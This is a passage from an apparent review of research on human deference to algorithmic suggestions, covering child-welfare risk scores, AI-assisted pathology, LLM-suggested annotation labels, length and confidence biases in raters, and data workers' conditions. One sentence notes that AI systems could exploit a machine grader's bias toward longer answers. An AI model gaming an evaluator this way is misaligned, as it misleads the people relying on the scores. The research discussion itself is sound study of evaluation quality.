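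In a later paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared reports that should have had the same score, adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. The odds that workers screened in a report were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. Investigators were also more likely to offer these families services or reopen an old case, which suggests the workers were right to be concerned. When a flag was wrongly missing, workers screened in the report about as often as when the flag was there, although most of these reports still displayed a fairly high score.

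The analysis did find a hint of automation bias in reports that were flagged by mistake. Their odds of being screened in were about twice as high, and investigators seemed to find less reason to act on them. However, there were only 41 of these reports, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly no effect to more than a fourfold increase in the odds. Even if the effect is real, its cause is unclear. Workers may have believed the flag meant the risk was high, or they may just not have wanted to ask a supervisor for approval to disagree with it.

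### When the score comes after the discussion

Recordings of people's discussions can help show thinking that their decisions alone do not. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see a risk score. Teams that could see the score opened it only after they had gone through the family's history, read the report, talked it over and reached a view. The whole process took an average of about twelve minutes per report.

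If the score agreed with a team's decision, the team said something like "sounds about right" and went on to the next family. The researchers never saw a team question such a score.

Scores in the middle of the range annoyed the caseworkers, who had to make a yes-or-no decision and could not see how an 8 or a 12 helped. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed, for each score, the predicted percentage of children whom the authorities would remove from home within two years. That figure was below 5% for scores under 9 and only 35% even for a score of 20. A score halfway up the scale therefore meant a chance of removal well below 50%, but the researchers never heard anyone discuss the percentages.

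When a score contradicted a team's view, the caseworkers usually looked for reasons why the score was wrong. They suggested that it gave too much weight to old events or to a parent's drinking, or that it ignored an injury in the new report. Some of these objections were fair, because the model used only historical records, not the new report. Others were guesses. Some caseworkers wrongly assumed that the model counted parents' criminal records.

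Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one case, a score of 16 led a team to take another look at a child's cuts, which might or might not have come from scratching. In the other, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, they contacted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a joint investigation. Both changes were towards doing more. (Only some of the 207 reports had a score, so the rate of change was higher than two in 207.)

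This could be algorithm aversion, but the study has no gold labels to show whether the teams were right, and a team that has judged a family correctly should resist a score that points the other way. The caseworkers' double standard looks less defensible, since they examined the tool's limitations only when they disagreed with it. Opening the score after making a decision may have encouraged this, because the teams already had a position to defend. No team saw the score first, so the transcripts can't show how much the order mattered.

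Counting changed decisions can also miss a tool's benefits. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial covering 4,681 reported families in another county. Teams of about five people could choose to consult a similar score, and did so in at least 73% of decisions. Children whose families' teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury than children in the control group. Yet these teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores.

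The score helped teams that didn't follow it, and their notes suggest that it did so by changing what they discussed. They paid more attention to family structure and to recent changes in the family's circumstances, which the model did not capture well. The benefits were greatest in complicated cases, including those where the teams had expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills think the score may have saved the teams from searching through a family's history and left more time to consider what the new allegation meant. They also estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone, although they had to infer this from the data because letting the algorithm decide was neither legal nor practical.

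High scores did change decisions in Northampton County. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), a randomised evaluation of 4,752 reports there, found that supervisors who received a score arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk. They changed little for children at lower risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. These supervisors received the score alongside the case records, whereas the Douglas County teams opened it after reaching a view. That may be why the supervisors used the score more, but they were also different people making a different decision. Professionals' trust in algorithms seems to vary, so a level measured in one county may not apply to another.

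### Working around the tool

Eiermann and colleagues describe a response that earlier researchers have called symbolic compliance. Officials who are required to use a score they consider useless go through the motions and decide as they would have done anyway. A log of who opened the score would show perfect compliance. Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool in Douglas County, and the transcripts don't establish that symbolic compliance happened there. But a log would look the same whether a team thought hard about a score or glanced at it, said it made sense and moved on.

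Workers have more options when they supply the tool's inputs. In *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) report on two years of research at a child welfare agency in Wisconsin, including observations of 80 meetings and interviews with 20 staff. The agency has to use the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) assessment, in which a caseworker answers 104 questions about a foster child. Its designers meant it for sharing information about a child's needs, but an algorithm now uses the answers to recommend mental health services, choose one of five levels of foster care and calculate how much the state pays the foster parents.

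Caseworkers had learned to work backwards from the result they needed. One child became severely unwell every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to give up work to provide full-time care. The assessment covered only the previous 30 days, so it could not allow for the expected crisis, and staff raised the child's scores in advance. Foster parents who had received $1,500 for one child expected the same for the next and pressed caseworkers to score that child accordingly. When the algorithm recommended a type of placement that had no vacancies, staff changed the answers to match a home that was available.

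Newer caseworkers learned from experienced ones how to raise the scores without attracting attention. Good foster homes were scarce, the basic payment was low, and moving a child from home to home does harm. The algorithm also reduced the payment when a child's behaviour improved, which penalised the foster parents who had helped most. For these reasons, although Saxena and Guha also use the word "gamification", they prefer "repair work", meaning the extra labour that staff put in to make a badly fitting system work for the people it is supposed to serve.

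Even when repair work helps the child, it leaves the agency with inaccurate records of children's needs, because the records also reflect the payments and placements that caseworkers were trying to obtain. Anyone who later uses those records to study foster children or train another algorithm will mistake the workarounds for facts. Raters with equally good intentions can also damage a dataset, for example by exaggerating the severity of an answer because they can't otherwise mark it unsafe on the form.

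The same agency had developed a second tool, called 7ei, to help staff consider how trauma had affected a child and the family. It tracked a case over time in seven areas rather than predicting a single outcome. Most of the staff Saxena and Guha interviewed appreciated it. The agency gave staff extensive training and held special meetings where experienced colleagues discussed each case. One person at each meeting knew the scoring rules, so the others could concentrate on the family. The tool took a lot of staff time. Staff at the agency manipulated the first tool but willingly used the second, which fits Lipsky's view that coping depends more on how an organisation arranges the work than on the character of its workers.

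### Pathologists against the clock

In child protection, the right answer is seldom known, so experiments with known answers are a useful complement. In one, by Rosbach and colleagues, pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with an AI's help. The AI was a working system, highly accurate on about half the images and often badly wrong on the others. Half the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a certain type of DNA test.

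The AI's estimate reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, the AI contradicted an expert's first judgement about the 25% threshold and the expert switched to the AI's answer. The switch corrected an error in 29 of these cases and introduced one in the other 38. Those 38 negative consultations make up the 7% rate, which is within the range of 6% to 11% that Rosbach and colleagues cite from earlier medical research. Although the experts' estimates moved closer to the truth on average, the AI's advice reversed more correct decisions than incorrect ones. A laboratory that only needed to know whether a sample was above 25% would care more about the reversals than the average improvement.

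Harmful reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, occurring in 19 of 280 assessments in each condition. They seemed more serious under time pressure, with an average error of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. Both results are uncertain. With only 19 harmful reversals in each group, the difference of about 8 points has a margin of error of roughly 12. The identical counts are also compatible with a real increase in frequency from 7% to about 11%.

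There is better evidence that the experts relied more on the AI when short of time. Their average reliance, measured with a variant of the weight of advice, rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase. More experienced experts relied on it less. The experts also felt more confident with the AI's help, and the more confident they felt while using it, the more they tended to rely on it. If raters are similar, asking them how sure they are will not reveal which of them are judging independently.

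### From caseworkers to raters

None of these professionals were grading AI outputs, so the findings apply to raters only as far as the work is similar. The main difference is that a risk score doesn't settle the caseworker's decision. The Douglas County score predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home, while the caseworkers had to decide whether to send an investigator. They could believe a score of 19 and still screen the report out because a social worker was already helping the family. But a rater who sees the label "safe" beside the warfarin conversation already has an answer to the question in the guidelines and can finish the task by accepting it. Raters will therefore probably accept suggested labels far more often than caseworkers follow risk scores, so the rarity of deference in child protection is no reason to expect it to be rare in grading.

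The hotline workers' success with wrong scores is also unlikely to carry over to ordinary raters. The workers could compensate for the fault because they had information the tool lacked, including the call itself and the correct family records. A rater and a machine grader usually read the same conversation. If the machine misses the interaction between ibuprofen and warfarin, nothing else on the screen will reveal it. Raters can be expected to correct a machine only when they have or can get information it lacks. A pharmacist, for instance, knows about drugs, and a programmer can run the code an AI has written.

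De-Arteaga and colleagues also caution that the hotline workers they studied had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and might have done worse if they had started with it. A rater who joins a project where every item already has a suggested label may never have practised grading without one.

Differences in time also make the comparison harder. Twelve minutes on each of 400 conversations would take a rater about 80 hours. Grimon and Mills found benefits in teams that discussed difficult cases and used the score to direct their attention, so the same benefits are unlikely when one person spends a minute on each item. The pathologists' ten seconds per image are closer to a rater's working conditions. They relied more on the AI under time pressure, and raters probably would too, at least when giving numerical grades. But the pathologists had the same ten seconds for every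 image, whereas a rater with a daily quota can spend less time on some conversations and more on others, so the effects of time pressure may be concentrated in the topics the rater has decided to skim.

Caseworkers' impatience with middling scores may well carry over to raters who see a machine's probability instead of a verdict. Suppose 2% of the answers in a queue are unsafe and the machine gives one of them a 30% chance of being unsafe. That answer is fifteen times as likely to be unsafe as a typical one, so it deserves a careful read. But a rater who has to choose between two buttons may read 30% as "probably safe".

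Raters' discretion varies between projects. Most of the hotline workers' decisions needed nobody's approval, and the only hint of automation bias came where workers needed approval to screen out a report. 41 reports are too few to base a policy on, but Beck and colleagues' finding that people made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right value is consistent with that hint. If organisers require a supervisor's approval to reject a label but not to accept one, more wrong labels are likely to get through.

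Accountability probably affects which machine errors people accept. Caseworkers most fear leaving a child in danger, and both of the decisions that changed in Douglas County moved towards doing more, as did the one case of deference that Snow found. Raters are accountable for whatever the organisers check. If raters are removed from a project for missing dangerous answers, they have good reason to accept a wrong "unsafe" label more readily than a wrong "safe" one. If the organisers reward agreement with the machine, raters are safest accepting every label. The Wisconsin caseworkers cared about the children and still changed their answers when payments depended on those answers, so conscientious raters may do the same.

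The two jobs are most alike in the feedback people get. When caseworkers screen in a report, an investigator visits the family and may find no cause for concern. When they screen one out, often nobody visits, and the agency may never learn that the decision was wrong. Similarly, an "unsafe" grade may go to a second reviewer, while a "safe" grade on the warfarin answer is just averaged with the other grades. Both groups are therefore more likely to learn about false alarms than about missed dangers, which gives them a distorted idea of how reliable the machine is. The organisers of a rating project can do more about this than a child protection agency can, because they can plant conversations with gold labels and wrong suggestions in the queue and tell raters afterwards which of those suggestions they accepted.

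## What happens to a grade when the rater is shown a suggested one?

Survey organisations had people review ready-made labels long before language models existed. One clerk gives each interview answer a code, such as an occupation number for "I drive a forklift", and a second clerk checks the codes. Survey researchers call this dependent verification, because the checker sees the first clerk's code. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, reported that checkers missed at least half of the coding errors. Independent verification hides the first code, much like a blind rating. It catches more errors, but it costs more, is harder to organise and introduces some errors of its own.

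More recent experiments put an AI model in the place of the first clerk.

### Tagging what people said about the pandemic

In 2022, New Yorkers met in small groups to talk about the pandemic and their decisions about vaccines. Community workers drew up 20 tags for what speakers mentioned, such as the influence of family and friends or mistrust of the vaccine. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had five crowdworkers read each of 200 quotes from these conversations and select every tag that applied.

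One group worked unaided. Three others saw tags suggested by a late-2023 version of GPT-4. The first saw a list headed "Suggested tags" under the quote, the second saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", and the third saw the suggested options highlighted in the form itself. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and with conversations from Boston. In total, 350 people made 7,000 annotations, and each person worked under only one set of conditions.

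To measure the influence of the suggestions, the researchers calculated what share of GPT-4's tags for each quote the raters had also chosen.

| Raters who chose the tag | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. When the form highlighted GPT-4's tags, all five raters agreed with it 38% of the time, the highest rate of the three. Anyone who judged quality by agreement between raters would have concluded that highlighting produced the best data.

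The suggestions also changed what the conversations appeared to be about. Unaided raters found four quotes in which someone said they had based a health decision on data. Raters who saw the plain list of suggestions found 19, enough to tie for the second most common personal motivation. A health department planning a vaccine campaign might spend its money differently depending on which count it used.

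The researchers had expected the suggestions to save time, but raters who saw them took longer. Unaided raters averaged 54 seconds per quote, compared with 66 for those who saw highlights and 78 or 79 for those who saw a list. However, only the raters who saw suggestions had to say how helpful and accurate the suggestions were. If answering that question took twelve seconds, it would explain the whole delay in the highlighted version, so the experiment can't show that suggestions slow people down.

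### Scoring a model against its own suggestions

This influence does the most damage when an organisation uses the resulting labels to judge the model that suggested them. Schroeder and colleagues measured the size of the problem with F1, a common score for tasks in which most items do not get a given label. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's tags that are right, with recall, the share of the right tags that the model found:

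F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If human tags define what is right, a model's F1 is twice the number of tags it shares with the humans, divided by the number the model gave plus the number the humans gave. Suppose a model applies a tag to 20 quotes and unaided raters apply it to 20, nine of which are the same. The model's F1 is 18/40, or 0.45. Now suppose the raters see the model's tags before choosing their own. If they accept eight that they would not have chosen unaided, they share 17 with the model and have 28 in all, so F1 rises to 34/48, or 0.71. If they also drop six of their own tags because the model didn't suggest them, F1 reaches 34/42, or 0.81, even though the model's output is the same throughout.

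The real figures were similar. GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 tags was 0.47 when measured against majority votes of unaided raters, and 0.79 when measured against raters who had seen its suggestions in a list. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the raters had seen Llama's suggestions. The increase varied widely by tag. GPT-4's score for spotting remarks about trust in community organisations rose from 0.28 to 0.82, but its score for remarks about life after the pandemic stayed at 0.81, perhaps because unaided raters already mostly agreed with GPT-4 on those.

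An organisation could evaluate a model this way by accident if it stores reviewed labels as gold labels and another team later uses them to test the machine grader that suggested them. A rival grader tested on the same set would lose points for correct grades wherever the raters had accepted one of the first grader's mistakes.

Experts can be influenced in the same way. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) gave four specialists in international policy transcripts of interviews about India's AI policy. Each specialist assigned topics to the paragraphs of one transcript without help, and to those of another after seeing topics suggested by an early-2024 version of GPT-4. The specialists' average agreement with GPT-4 (Cohen's kappa) was 0.44 without the suggestions and 0.72 with them. Measured against the specialists' labels, GPT-4's precision rose from 44% to 71% and its recall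 from 58% to 80%.

Unlike the crowdworkers, these specialists worked much faster with suggestions, covering 225 words a minute instead of 96. At 225 words a minute, which is close to an ordinary reading speed, they had little time to choose among 20 topics. With only four specialists and four transcripts, the exact numbers mean little, but agreement with GPT-4 was higher with suggestions for every specialist and every transcript.

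In an earlier stage of the study, the specialists had compiled the list of topics. The two who saw GPT-4's list of 22 topics mostly grouped or removed its entries and finished with 12, while the two who worked without it finished with 27. The final list, which all four agreed on, had 20 topics, including five that GPT-4 had missed entirely. One of these was policing and surveillance, which came up in few paragraphs but which the specialists insisted on keeping. The two who saw GPT-4's list could easily have rejected a bad topic, but to notice a missing one they had to look beyond the list. Failing to notice a missing topic resembles an error of omission in the cockpit experiments.

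### Checking figures that have a right answer

None of this shows that the assisted labels were wrong, because nobody had established the correct tags. Beck and colleagues (*Harvard Data Science Review*, 2026) used a task with known answers. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure for a particular year and type of emission, "according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions, so they controlled which ones were wrong and how.

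The design drew on four principles that Lyberg and colleagues had proposed to explain why checkers miss errors:

- People try to save mental effort. To test this, the researchers made half the participants type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion.
- People use rules of thumb, such as trusting their first impression. For half the participants the first three suggestions were all correct, and for the other half they were all wrong.
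- Liking or trusting a source can override reasoning. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation.
- People expect a system to follow some logic, so they assume there is a reason behind each suggestion. The experiment did not test this principle, because it had no way to observe what participants assumed.

The results come from the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right. Participants judged about two thirds of the suggestions correctly. Accepting every suggestion would have been right 43% of the time and rejecting every one 57%, so the participants' checking helped, but not by much.

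Participants who had to type a figure accepted more wrong suggestions, as the first principle predicts, but rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but the difference was not significant once Beck and colleagues adjusted for attitudes, time spent and demographics. In an ordinary queue, where most suggested labels are right, requiring raters to type a figure could raise overall accuracy while letting more wrong labels through.

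Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. Participants who were more sceptical of AI caught more wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more right ones. It would be premature to recruit sceptics on this evidence, because most of the counted suggestions were wrong, so a general tendency to reject them improved accuracy. That tendency might not help in a queue where nearly all the suggestions are right.

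The quality of the first three suggestions made no clear difference to how participants handled the other seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have judged each figure afresh, or may have held opinions about AI that three examples could not change. Another possible explanation is that an early error can damage trust only if the person notices it. A small bonus for accuracy did not help either, possibly because participants were limited by what they knew and not by how hard they tried.

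The kinds of error participants missed support that explanation. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or the wrong type of emission. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure, even though those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Recognising that one suggestion was correct required knowing that there are two accepted ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

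They also spent about 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not, whereas the rater in the warfarin example accepted a label after four seconds. Many of these people seem to have looked at the table and missed the error in the figure.

The experiment had no group that extracted the figures without suggestions, which Beck and colleagues list as a limitation. People without suggestions might have misapplied the rules just as often, so the 69% of rule-based errors that participants missed can't be attributed to the suggestions.

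### The same wrong grade from a colleague

People may also accept a wrong suggestion from another person. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how much the source matters by asking 1,339 Greek teachers to review a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. About half the teachers read that the grade came from a colleague, and the other half that it came from an AI. A list showed which of the pupil's five answers were correct, so the fair grade was easy to work out. It was 8 in one version, making the suggestion too harsh, and 2 in another, making it too generous.

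When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' own grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought it came from a colleague, and 1.6 if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 22% larger with the AI. When the suggestion was too generous, the averages were 1.9 for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The teachers' grades were therefore furthest from the fair grade when the suggestion was too generous, whichever source they believed it had. This is weak evidence that a wrong "safe" label could be dangerous in safety grading even if raters trust an AI no more than a colleague.

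The harsh version is some of the cleanest evidence that merely attributing a wrong grade to a machine can give it more influence, though the reason is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers thinking the AI was more competent, but on average the teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both versions. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their grades, so they may have been justifying those choices.

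### Matters of opinion and matters of fact

The crowdworkers who tagged quotes followed most of GPT-4's suggestions, while those who checked emissions figures rejected many of the wrong ones. These results are hard to compare directly. Schroeder and colleagues included unaided raters, so they could show that the suggestions changed people's answers, but without gold labels they couldn't tell whether the answers got worse. Beck and colleagues had gold labels, but they had no unaided raters and so couldn't measure how accurate people would have been without the suggestions.

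The tasks also differed in kind. Beck's dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), distinguishes objective tasks, where raters try to find the true label, from subjective ones, where disagreement between raters is itself informative. Raters can check a suggested figure against an emissions table, but a quote seldom shows so plainly that a suggested tag is wrong. If someone says that a pastor they trust explained the vaccine to them, a rater could reasonably choose the tag for trust, health education or both. A rater who would have chosen only one has little reason to reject the other when GPT-4 suggests it.

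Raters could also easily leave out a tag. Unaided raters had to consider 20 tags for every quote, and a satisficing rater might stop after finding one or two that fitted. Unaided majorities did not choose 60% of GPT-4's tags, but some of these may have been good tags that the raters overlooked. In the emissions task, participants had to answer a direct question about a single figure, so they could not skip it in this way.

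But the distinction between fact and opinion is a matter of degree. Participants missed most of the rule-based errors, even though these had a correct answer. To a rater who doesn't know the rule, a wrong figure can seem as plausible as a debatable tag. Safety grading often involves both kinds of judgement. A rater can look up whether ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, but whether a rude joke about a user's weight is harmful depends partly on who is judging.

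A suggested label can do harm on questions of the second kind even if no individual grade is clearly wrong. Suppose that, of five raters who see no suggestion, three find the joke acceptable and two find it harmful. The company can learn from this split that a large minority of users may object. It loses that information if a suggested "safe" label leads all five raters to call the joke acceptable.

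### Do suggestions teach raters the task?

A more favourable reading of the experiment with the quotes is that the suggestions taught inexperienced raters what the tags meant, a possibility Schroeder and colleagues raise themselves. In that case, the assisted labels would be better than the unaided ones, and 0.79 would be closer to GPT-4's true score than 0.47. Raters who saw suggestions said they understood the task better and felt more confident in their answers. They probably needed the help, because the published guide to the tags illustrates fear of catching the virus with a sentence about a church arranging childcare, apparently copied from another tag by mistake.

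The researchers included questions to check understanding, and raters failed 11.6% of them, with no significant difference between the groups. This is reassuring about gross misunderstanding, but it is weak evidence about learning. Nearly all the raters in an earlier test had agreed on the answers to these questions, so the questions were probably too easy to reveal a better grasp of the difficult tags.

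The F1 scores also don't show whether the raters copied the suggestions or learned the correct tags from them. GPT-4 and Llama each scored 0.79 against the raters who had seen that model's suggestions, but only 0.62 against each other. Copying could explain this, because it would have moved the two groups of raters towards different models. But the scores also fit learning. If both groups had learned the correct tags, each model matched those tags with an F1 of 0.79, and the models' mistakes were unrelated, the models would match each other at about 0.79 × 0.79, which is 0.62. This explanation requires that GPT-4 and Llama seldom make the same mistakes, which is a generous assumption about two language models.

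A better test of whether raters learned the task or copied the suggestions would be to score each model against the raters who saw the other model's suggestions. GPT-4 should do about as well against the group that saw Llama's tags as against the group that saw its own if the raters learned, and worse if they copied. Researchers could also remove the suggestions after some practice and see whether the raters' improvement lasts. Beck and colleagues' participants did no better after three correct suggestions than after three wrong ones, but this is only weak evidence against quick learning because three examples give raters little to learn from.

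Even if raters do learn from the suggestions, they learn the model's interpretation of the task, which may not be the one the task's designers intended. GPT-4's F1 against unaided raters was only 0.20 for the tag on health education and support, which suggests that it interpreted the tag differently. The guide limits that tag to cases where community health educators influenced someone's decisions. If GPT-4 also applied it whenever a speaker mentioned getting health advice, raters who learned from its suggestions would do the same, and GPT-4's score would rise because they had adopted its definition. A consistent definition might still be useful to someone labelling a large archive, even if it came from a model. But the score would be meaningless as a test of GPT-4 until a person who knew what the tag was for, such as one of the community workers who wrote it, had checked the quotes without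 seeing GPT-4's answers.

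## What shortcuts do raters take when no verdict is shown?

Raters who aren't shown a machine's verdict can still satisfice by judging an answer on what they can see at a glance, such as its length or how confident it sounds. Their time is limited, and the most important qualities of an answer are often the slowest to check.

### Confident answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. They had five language models, including Meta's Llama 2, write how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries. For some answers, they added a hidden instruction to sound authoritative or uncertain. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers checked 300 answers themselves for comparison.

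| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | Researchers found a factual error in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported half as many factual errors in assertive answers as in ordinary ones, although the researchers found slightly more. They reported the most errors in cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style and knew the experiment's purpose, so their error rates are rough, but that can't plausibly explain a gap as large as the one between 2% and 25%. Difficult vocabulary made little difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

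Crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but few can have spent long on this. They earned 60p per pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read both answers and check each for seven kinds of error.

### Length and layout

Much of the evidence on length comes from public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, volunteers put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a term for length to the site's Bradley–Terry model:

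P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γz))

Here *z* is the length of A's answer minus the length of B's, divided by their combined length, and *γ* measures how strongly votes follow length. A 20-word difference therefore gives a *z* of 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 words long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20. The researchers added similar terms for headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. Once they adjusted for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

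A 2025 follow-up, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, estimated a coefficient of 0.24 for length, about eight times the one for headings. If the units are standard deviations, as is usual in such comparisons, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of votes. Very positive language had about the same small effect as headings.

Arena voters have no quota and no piece rate, so working conditions can't explain their preference for long answers. The preference may not be a shortcut either, because longer answers often contain more information. Hu et al. (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that length influences machine graders through the amount of information in an answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality that comes with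 it. A better test would be to pad some answers with words that add no information and check whether they win more votes.

Layout raises the same problem, since a list can make instructions easier to follow. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues report that human evaluators, like many machine graders, strongly favour lists, links, bold text and emojis. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another leaderboard, which adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. Slow loading may annoy a voter, but it doesn't make the answer less accurate.

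Even a preference that raters share with users can cause problems once developers compete on it. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), the designers of AlpacaEval, a leaderboard with a machine grader, at first did not correct the grader's bias toward longer answers because people showed a similar bias. AI systems could then exploit the grader's bias in ways that human raters probably would not have rewarded.

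### First answers, first impressions and uniform grades

Krosnick's account of satisficing predicts that some raters will pick the first acceptable answer they read. Order effects are well documented in machine graders, whose verdicts can change when the two answers swap places, as *DIAL* (2026) notes. It is less clear how large these effects are among people who grade AI answers. Designers often randomise the order so that no model benefits from coming first, but the better model still loses votes. If 30% of raters always pick the first answer, a model that careful raters prefer 70% of the time will win only 64% of votes (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5).

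First impressions can also affect grades on unrelated criteria. Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers to a different question. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the question. The researchers suspect that raters decided the answer was bad and then assumed it had other faults.

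Stopping at the first good reason is harder to demonstrate. When a separate group gave each answer a single quality score, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A refusal is easier to spot than a factual error, so raters may have stopped there. But users may reasonably prefer an answer with a small mistake to no answer. Raters who had just checked for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely, which suggests that the other raters had given the errors less thought.

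Giving every item the same grade is hard to detect in safety work because that grade is usually right. In a queue where 2% of answers are unsafe, a rater who marks everything "safe" is right 98% of the time but misses every unsafe answer. If the organisers check 20 of those grades at random, there is a 67% chance that all 20 answers are safe and the rater gets a perfect score.

### When quick grading works

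Fast grading can still be accurate if the judgement is easy. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, raters were shown pairs of answers, and they scored an answer to the wrong question below the other answer more than 97% of the time. They were paid 30p to score a pair for quality, which at the median pay rate implies less than a minute and a half per pair. Chance-corrected agreement between raters was 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal, but 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error.

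Speed alone is therefore a poor guide to quality. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared 60 pairs of stories on six qualities. The fastest rater took a median of 108 seconds per pair, although reading both stories at an ordinary speed would take nearly four minutes. Leaving out this rater changed the results about as much as leaving out some of the slower ones. However, the stories had no correct grades and the raters agreed little with one another, so the fast rater may have been as good as the others, or they may all have been unreliable.

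Raters also speed up as they go. In the emissions experiment, where participants did see suggestions, Beck and colleagues found that the average time fell from 71 seconds on the first three tables to 48 on the others. Practice or fatigue could explain the drop. Participants who spent longer in total also rejected more correct figures, perhaps because unsure people take longer.

### What the job rewards

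Many raters can't choose to spend longer on a hard question. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them. Many of them rated Google's products through contractors. Their median pay was $15 an hour. The union recruited participants through social media and workers' networks, so the survey's percentages may not represent the whole workforce.

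Among these workers, 69% had a target time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. One contractor had five paid minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours, and any extra time was unpaid. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on because the target was too short.

Skipping can lower accuracy on the hardest items. Raters who realise that the warfarin question needs research they have no time for will skip it, so the grades will come from raters who saw only a friendly answer about a sore knee.

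Other raters may grade only what they understand. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage raters to pass specialised answers to someone with the right expertise, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater without medical knowledge could then give the warfarin answer good marks for tone and structure without checking the drug interaction.

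Raters also have to work out what their checkers want. Only 14% of those surveyed thought the standards for keeping their job were completely clear, and 31% had been suspended at some point, usually without pay. A fact-checker described instructions that changed three or four times in quick succession. A former rater with business expertise said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked them down, and that managers had advised raising the average by submitting more good work instead of appealing.

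Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reports that content moderators at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had to be 97% accurate but could not ask each other too many questions. Fraizer doesn't explain how the company calculated accuracy. If accuracy was the share of grades that were correct, and 2% of answers were unsafe, a moderator could meet the target by marking every answer "safe".

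Penalties for disagreeing with the majority can lead raters to give a grade they know is wrong. Suppose three people grade the warfarin answer and the odd one out loses pay. One of them knows the answer is unsafe but thinks each of the others has only a 30% chance of noticing. That rater has a 49% chance (0.7²) of being the odd one out after answering "unsafe", but only a 9% chance (0.3²) after answering "safe". If all three know about the interaction but reason this way, they will all choose "safe".

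Low pay can also raise the cost of usable answers. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) used crowdworkers to judge whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. The study had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 crowdworkers for inattention or poor quality, which raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $41 to $93. Local students cost $69 for the same number and were right more often, although the student group was too small to establish a real difference.

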